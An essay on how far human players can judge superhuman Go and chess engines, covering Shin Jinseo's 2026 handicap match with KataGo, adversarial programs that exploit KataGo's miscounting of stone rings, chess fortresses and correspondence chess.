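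The two stones were worth about 18 points. Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026), a course on the three games, describes the handicap and the extra time as an attempt to give both sides roughly equal chances. Shin chose the handicap himself. He told Busan Ilbo afterwards that games on even terms are still too hard and that a human doing his best can barely hold out. He didn't think he had beaten AI, but he had become convinced that people can narrow the gap.

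The organisers also seem to have weakened KataGo in a less visible way. In its ordinary mode, KataGo looks for moves that work against an opponent as strong as itself. This is a poor way to recover 18 points from a human, because it doesn't distinguish threats a person will easily answer from threats a person will probably get wrong. KataGo therefore has a handicap mode, trained on games in which one side had more playouts than the other, so that it learned which aggressive moves succeed against an opponent who sees less. In *KataGo new run*, Wu, posting as lightvector (2020), suggested this mode for reviewing handicap games from White's side. Morse says the match used a reduced version of these features, and that the sponsors talked of restoring them for a rematch in 2027 and letting KataGo calculate while Shin is thinking.

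Morse estimates that engines win about 90 per cent of casual two-stone games against professionals, with each player given a minute a move. If Shin's chance of winning each game had been 10 per cent, he would have had a less than 3 per cent chance of winning at least two of the three. At 30 per cent a game, he would have had about a 22 per cent chance. Three games are far too few to measure his strength, but the rate from casual games probably doesn't apply to the best player in the world with five hours on his clock.

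### Guessing why an engine played a move

KataGo's first move in the first game approached a corner from unusually far away. Shin thought this meant the engine was in its handicap mode and was choosing moves to exploit him instead of the best ones. Morse thought the same when he saw the move. Shin responded by playing too defensively, which left him short of points. He then dived into the centre and started a fight, and he resigned after 245 moves, as Lee Bok-jin (2026) reported in *이세돌 이후 10년… 신진서도 넘지 못한 AI의 벽*.

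It is unclear whether Shin guessed correctly. Morse now believes the mode was not fully on, but he calls KataGo's move astoundingly unlikely without it. The move was still possible because there is a little randomness in which moves the search examines.

Either way, Shin's guess about the move hurt him more than the move itself. When a human opponent plays a strange move, a professional who knows the player can usually work out its purpose. An engine's move comes without an explanation, and Shin could not see the engine's settings. He knew a good deal about how KataGo works, but in this game that knowledge led him to play worse.

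An engine's reputation has a similar effect. Yangcheng Evening News observed that when an engine starts a fight or leaves one of its weak groups undefended, its opponent tends to assume that the engine has already found an answer. This assumption is usually sensible, but a player who always makes it will never punish the engine's mistakes, even those he could have read out himself.

### A memorised corner

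Shin prepared an opening for the second game around the flying dagger, the complicated standard pattern that KataGo's networks once had trouble with. The pattern fills a large part of the board and is one of the few long sequences that professionals still learn in full. Shin played it without error because he had memorised KataGo's answers.

The pattern helped him in two ways. The result is roughly fair to both sides, so he kept his 18-point lead, with much less open space left in which KataGo could win the points back. It also spared him some difficult decisions. He made about 145 moves in the game and his lead shrank by about 14 points, or a tenth of a point per move. If 25 of his moves came from memory and lost no points, they saved him about two and a half points at that rate, in a game he won by 4.5.

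Morse also suggests that KataGo entered the pattern because a human was likely to make mistakes in the complications. This is hard to reconcile with the settings he describes, in which KataGo chooses moves as if its opponent were equally strong, so the chance of human mistakes in a long sequence should not affect its choice. More likely, KataGo rated the moves as the best available.

Shin's preparation covered only part of the game. Later, KataGo attacked in a position that no one could have prepared for, and Shin admitted afterwards that he had thought for a time that he was losing. He calmed himself, found the right move and survived the fight. Morse says that no one had done this against an engine before. Spectators who ran KataGo at home for longer than 20 seconds a move found different moves for White during the fight, some of which might have made it harder for Shin.

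### Did Shin read better than KataGo?

Morse thinks that in all three games Shin calculated better than KataGo and lost points only because he could not judge accurately which of the resulting positions was best.

Shin once said something similar. In 2019, aged 18, he lost to HanDol, an engine made by a South Korean games company. "There was a big difference in judgment," he said, according to Aju News. His account is firsthand, but it concerns a different engine and a much younger Shin, and it doesn't show that his reading was as good as the engine's.

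Morse bases his conclusion on watching and analysing the games, and the conditions favoured it. Shin could spend ten minutes reading a fight that KataGo had to settle in 20 seconds. The third game tested the claim least, because Shin avoided fighting and played for secure territory. Morse also remarks that a person who fights an engine has already lost without knowing it. This can be true even if the person reads better, because the mistake may lie in the decision to fight. In the first game, Shin may have read every line correctly and still have been wrong to think that the centre was a good place to fight.

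Analyzing the game records with KataGo, which is published, would allow a rough check of whether Shin's mistakes came from judgment or reading. The check would cover every move on which he lost at least half a point. If KataGo's network ranks the better move first without any search, he probably misjudged the position. If the better move emerges only after thousands of playouts, he more likely missed something in his reading. The division would be inexact because a network learns some tactics in training, but it would be better evidence than a spectator's impression.

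Shin's judgment helped him greatly in the third game, where he deliberately gave up small amounts of territory to remove complications. He started 18.5 points ahead and finished 11.5 ahead after playing about 110 moves, so he lost about 0.06 points a move, when losing about 0.17 a move would have erased his lead. To do this well, a player has to know what kinds of position he finds difficult, and KataGo's evaluation doesn't measure that. Shin told Busan Ilbo that he felt sure of winning before move 100, because he expected the territories to keep their shape even if he lost a little.

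Morse rightly doubts that Shin could hold KataGo close on nearly even terms, though he points out that a loss of seven points might suggest it, since that is about what the first move is worth without komi. Shin's method depended on having points to give away. KataGo was also losing from the first move, and an engine in that situation may choose risky moves that lose a point or two if the opponent answers well, which would hide some of Shin's own losses.

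### Which account of learning the match supports

The fight in the second game favours the building account. Shin was in an unfamiliar position without an engine's help, against an opponent stronger than any human, and he played well enough to keep his lead. Someone who had only memorised engine moves would probably have collapsed there. His play in the corner before the fight looks more like replacement, because he relied on his memory of KataGo's evaluations.

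Shin's explanation was that after the first defeat he stopped imitating AI and went back to his own Go, according to Edaily's *"AI 흉내보다 내 바둑 뒀다"* (2026). This must be incomplete, since the next game opened with moves he had learned from KataGo, but it may still describe how he chose his moves once the corner was finished.

The match isn't enough to establish that studying with engines produced this ability. Go Magic says it was meant to show that people can learn to play better with AI's help, but there is no record of an earlier champion playing KataGo on these terms for comparison. Lee Sedol beat AlphaGo in one game on even terms in 2016, before any professional had trained with a superhuman engine, though AlphaGo was then much weaker than today's KataGo. Shin is also the world's best player by a wide margin, so his success is weak evidence about the other professionals who use the same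 software.

The match also did not test whether Shin could catch KataGo in a serious error. According to Morse, the engine's best-known weakness played no part in Shin's wins. Morse thinks exploiting it would have been a poor way to win.

### A ring of stones that KataGo miscounted

Wang, Gleave and colleagues exposed that weakness in 2022 by training a program solely to beat KataGo (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2023). The program played repeatedly against a fixed copy of KataGo that could not learn from its defeats, and its search used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies. After training, it won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo running at superhuman settings.

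It did so without being good at Go. *Champion Model Is No Go* notes that even a middling human player could counter its moves. The program had learned to steer KataGo into one kind of position that KataGo badly misjudges.

In that position KataGo, playing Black, has a closed ring of connected stones around a small white group that it cannot capture. More white stones surround the ring. The ring has no safe internal space, so White can capture it by filling all its liberties.

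Suppose the ring has six liberties left and the white stones around it have eight, with none in common. Black moves first, and each side fills the other's liberties. After six moves each, White has captured the ring and Black still has two liberties to fill. Any competent player can see this by counting. Black therefore has to act earlier, by connecting the ring to a safe group or breaking through the white stones outside. KataGo instead kept rating the ring as safe and played elsewhere, often until it was too late to save the ring, which was large enough that losing it lost the game.

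One hypothesis that Wu and others have considered is that rings cause errors because the network counts a chain's liberties by passing information along it from stone to stone. This process finishes in a chain with two ends, but in a ring the same information can travel round and come back, so the network may count some liberties twice. In the example, Black would then appear to have up to 12 liberties against White's eight, and the evaluation would not reflect the danger. This fits the errors well, but it remains a hypothesis because a neural network doesn't contain a counting procedure that someone can simply read off.

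More search didn't reliably solve the problem. The search uses the network to rate the positions it reaches, and the network made the same mistake in nearly all of them until the capture was only a few moves away.

Human players could understand the trick as soon as they saw it. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, studied the program's games and then won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based bot on a public Go server without computer help. He built the encirclement slowly, playing in other parts of the board before completing it. A human opponent would have noticed the encirclement.

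### Why no professional found it first

By then professionals had been studying with KataGo for about three years without discovering the weakness. This is only weak evidence against their ability to notice when the engine is wrong, the third part of an independent standpoint, because they had hardly any opportunity to discover it. Closed rings around a living group almost never arise between strong players, because someone acts long before the ring is complete. A professional who checks his own games with KataGo could go a whole career without seeing one. To find the weakness deliberately, he would have had to do what the adversarial program did and play many strange, seemingly losing games against the engine, with no obvious reason to do so.

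A program was much better than people at finding KataGo's mistakes, because it could try enormous numbers of bad ideas. People were good at recognising a mistake once it was found, because they could count the liberties themselves. Professionals were also unlikely to learn the mistake from KataGo. If a player saw that a ring of stones had two liberties left while KataGo gave its owner a 99 per cent chance of winning, the player would trust the count over the engine.

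Small errors in judgment are harder to prove, because there is nothing to count. Morse says that anyone who really understands Go can find mistakes in KataGo's recommendations. He thinks there are many more misjudged types of position, and that the ring became famous because it was the easiest to understand. If he is right about the number, the known errors are a biased sample, because they are the ones somebody could prove by reading out the moves. They tell us little about whether players can detect an engine's misjudgment of influence or of a quiet position.

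Go endgames offer a way to study such subtle mistakes. Late in a game, the board often divides into separate areas where a move in one doesn't affect the others. Mathematicians can calculate the exact value of each area and combine them to find the best move and the final score without relying on an engine. *Analysing KataGo* (2024) used puzzles of this kind to compare KataGo with an exact solver. Stronger networks chose better moves, but KataGo still had trouble matching perfect play. The positions KataGo gets wrong would make a good test for professionals because the wrong move would look reasonable, unlike leaving a ring of stones to be captured. The professionals could be asked to choose between KataGo's move and the correct one without knowing which was which.

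### Retraining, and more rings

KataGo's developers responded by adding positions from these attacks to its training. Morse says that the well-known attacks no longer work, and that players on a computer Go forum are always keen to hear of new positions KataGo misreads, so that it can train on those too. He finds the attacks rather boring because each defeats only the current version of KataGo.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested how well such repairs work in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). They trained a new attacker against the December 2023 KataGo network, which had been through the extra training. The attacker won 91 per cent of its games.

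They then tried two other defences. For one, they alternated between training an attacker and retraining KataGo to withstand it. After nine rounds, a new attacker still won 81 per cent of its games against the retrained KataGo. For the other, they built an engine with a different type of network, a transformer, which can directly relate distant points on the board. An attacker won 78 per cent of its games against it. Most of the successful attacks again used rings, in new shapes or with new arrangements of stones around them.

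Morse's optimism and these results conflict less than they seem to. As he says, a person who tries the original trick on a recent KataGo will probably lose. But the engine apparently learned from the repair only how to handle the kinds of ring it had seen, not the general fact that a ring's liberties must be counted like any other chain's. A person who understands the first example needs no others, because the same count works for every shape of ring. Hills treats this ability to apply a reason to an altered case as part of understanding. On this narrow matter, an ordinary club player has the ability that KataGo lacked in 2023.

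In July 2026, KataGo's developers released networks that also use transformers and are stronger than the old ones in normal play. This doesn't show that the new networks can resist adversarial attacks, because every network that Tseng and colleagues defeated was also superhuman in normal play. No one seems to have published an attempt to train a new attacker against the 2026 networks.

The practical consequences for professionals are small, because they will rarely meet a ring in a tournament and can count liberties if they do. Checking with a second engine might not help, since the original attack also worked to some extent against other engines.

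### Three centuries of work on one Go problem

People and engines have sometimes corrected each other over a longer period. One example is problem 120 of the *Igo Hatsuyoron*, a collection that the Japanese master Inoue Dosetsu Inseki compiled in 1713. Black is to play on a nearly full board, where several large groups are racing to capture one another. The correct line runs for well over 100 moves, and a mistake at any point can change the winner. The professional Fujisawa Hideyuki and his students are said to have worked on it for about 1,000 hours before he published a solution in 1982, and later analysts found moves that he had missed.

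Ordinary engines were little help. The main line leads to a rare kind of standoff in which whichever side moves first ends up worse off, and networks trained on normal games had never learned to evaluate it. They also missed some of the key moves, which look pointless until much later. In 2019 Wu trained a version of KataGo that started many of its practice games from positions in the problem. He described the results in *Deep-Learning the Hardest Go Problem in the World*.

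This version confirmed much of what human analysts had found over the years, although nobody had given it their solution. It also proposed improvements they had missed. The analysts did not simply accept these, and found mistakes in about half of the engine's practice games they checked.

The engine could examine far more candidate moves than the analysts and did not exclude ugly ones. But the analysts had spent years on a single position and knew exactly how its standoff worked, so they could tell when the engine had entered it at a disadvantage. They could also prove their corrections, because the fights are long but end in definite captures.

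The analysts had unlimited time, one position and no opponent, so a professional preparing for next week's game cannot be expected to do the same. The analysts' work shows that people who know a subject thoroughly enough can maintain their own judgment alongside a superhuman engine. It also shows how much effort this can take, even when every claim about the position can be checked.

### Fortresses in chess

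A more familiar type of position that engines misjudge is the fortress in chess, where the attacker has extra pieces but cannot break through the weaker side's defence.

In one of the smallest examples of a position engines misjudge, White has a king, a bishop that moves on light squares and a pawn on the h-file, at the right-hand edge of the board. Black has only a king, which stands in the corner at h8, where the pawn would have to promote. A count of material puts White four pawns ahead, but the position is a draw. The corner is a dark square, so the bishop can never attack it. If White takes away the king's other squares, Black has no legal move and is not in check, which is a draw by stalemate.

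Modern engines get this position right because they can consult databases that contain the exact result of every position with up to seven pieces. With more pieces on the board, they rely on evaluation and search. In 2017 the Penrose Institute, founded by the physicist Roger Penrose, published a position designed to defeat engines. White has a king and four pawns. Black has a king, a queen, two rooks, three bishops and five pawns, which puts Black ahead by the equivalent of 29 pawns. Engines of the time evaluated the position as an easy win for Black.

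But Black's king, queen and rooks are trapped behind blocked pawns and cannot move. The three bishops can move, but only on dark squares, so they can never attack White's pawns, which stand on light squares, or White's king if it stays on light squares too. White only has to avoid capturing one of the trapped rooks, which would let the other pieces out. After 50 moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move, either player can claim a draw.

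A person can see the draw in a minute or two, because one argument about the colours of squares covers every possible continuation. An engine instead searches particular lines, and at the end of each one Black still has all the extra pieces. To find the draw, it would have to search every line to the 50-move limit, which is 100 single moves away.

Players can also recognize a fortress from the engine's evaluation. When one side is really winning, the evaluation normally grows as the engine searches deeper or as the game goes on. In a fortress it can stay at, say, +3 pawns for 30 moves while the pieces shuffle back and forth. Grandmasters know this sign and distrust such evaluations. This is a modest example of the third ability, and practice with engines may even have strengthened it, because players have to see engines fail this way to learn to recognize the failure.

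An unchanging engine evaluation doesn't prove that a position is a fortress, because some winning plans also need 30 quiet moves before anything changes. A player who assumes a fortress whenever the evaluation stays the same will be wrong fairly often. There appear to be no figures on how often grandmasters judge these positions correctly.

### What a person adds to an engine

If people can spot some errors that engines miss, a person with an engine should play better than the engine alone. Chess players tested this idea in 2005, when the website Playchess held a freestyle tournament that allowed entrants any help they liked. Several grandmasters entered with strong engines, but two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won using several ordinary computers. Their official ratings were 1685 and 1398, roughly the level of club players.

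Garry Kasparov made the result famous in *The Chess Master and the Computer* (2010), where he concluded that weak players who worked well with their machines could beat strong players who worked badly with theirs. Cramton and Stephen knew which engine to trust in which kind of position, and they gave the engines more time on questions where the engines disagreed. They didn't need to judge the positions themselves, which in most cases they could not have done.

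This was a real contribution, but closer to management than to chess judgment. It resembles Lange's advice to hold back when an equally reliable authority disagrees. It also depended on the engines of 2005, which had different weaknesses and made enough mistakes for a careful operator to catch. One tournament victory could also have involved some luck.

Programs have since taken over part of the operator's job. In *Diversifying AI*, Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues (2023) trained a group of AlphaZero players to choose different kinds of moves. The group solved twice as many puzzles from a very hard set as the ordinary AlphaZero did, including positions by Penrose. Choosing the most suitable player for each opening raised the group's strength by 50 rating points. The gain came from variety among the players, and no human took part.

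Go has less evidence of this kind. At AlphaGo's last public event, in May 2017, five leading Chinese professionals, consulting with each other, lost to AlphaGo. In another game, two professionals played each other, each alternating moves with AlphaGo as a partner. The pairs were well matched, but the format couldn't show what a human adviser who chose when to intervene might add, because a person who has to make every second move usually weakens the team.

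### Correspondence chess

The longest-running test is correspondence chess, where players have days to think about each move. The International Correspondence Chess Federation allows them to use engines, and nearly all leading players do. They let the engines run for hours, explore lines the engines neglect, and compare the results.

Most games are drawn, including roughly nine in ten in recent world championship finals, where a player may take the title with one or two wins in 16 games. A perfectly played game of chess is very probably a draw, so if both sides play well enough, a helpful human and a useless one will get nearly the same results. The draws therefore don't establish that humans no longer add anything, as some people infer.

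A player whose own contribution made him win 7 per cent of his games and lose 3 per cent, with 90 per cent drawn, would score 52 per cent on average. He would need about 250 games, or more than 15 championship finals, for that advantage of two percentage points to reach twice its standard error. A final takes about two years, so a player could be distinctly better than his rivals at working with engines for his whole career without his results proving it.

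Draws limit how much a person can add in practice, at least against opponents with good engines. Whatever insight a correspondence player has seldom turns an equal position into a win. Players probably use it mostly to choose openings that keep the game complicated, and to recognise fortresses before the engine detects them, so they can avoid them when ahead and aim for them when behind.

The missing comparison is with an unguided engine. If the federation secretly entered one in a few hundred games, with its operator always playing the engine's first choice after a fixed number of hours, the difference between its score and the human players' would measure what the players contribute. Wins alone would not show how often players were right to overrule their engines, so it would also be worth recording each time they did and checking the position later with a stronger engine.

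We would learn more from such records about correspondence specialists than about professionals at the board. A correspondence player can spend three days checking a doubt with an engine. When KataGo attacked Shin in the second game, he had a few minutes, and no engine, to decide whether to believe his own reading.
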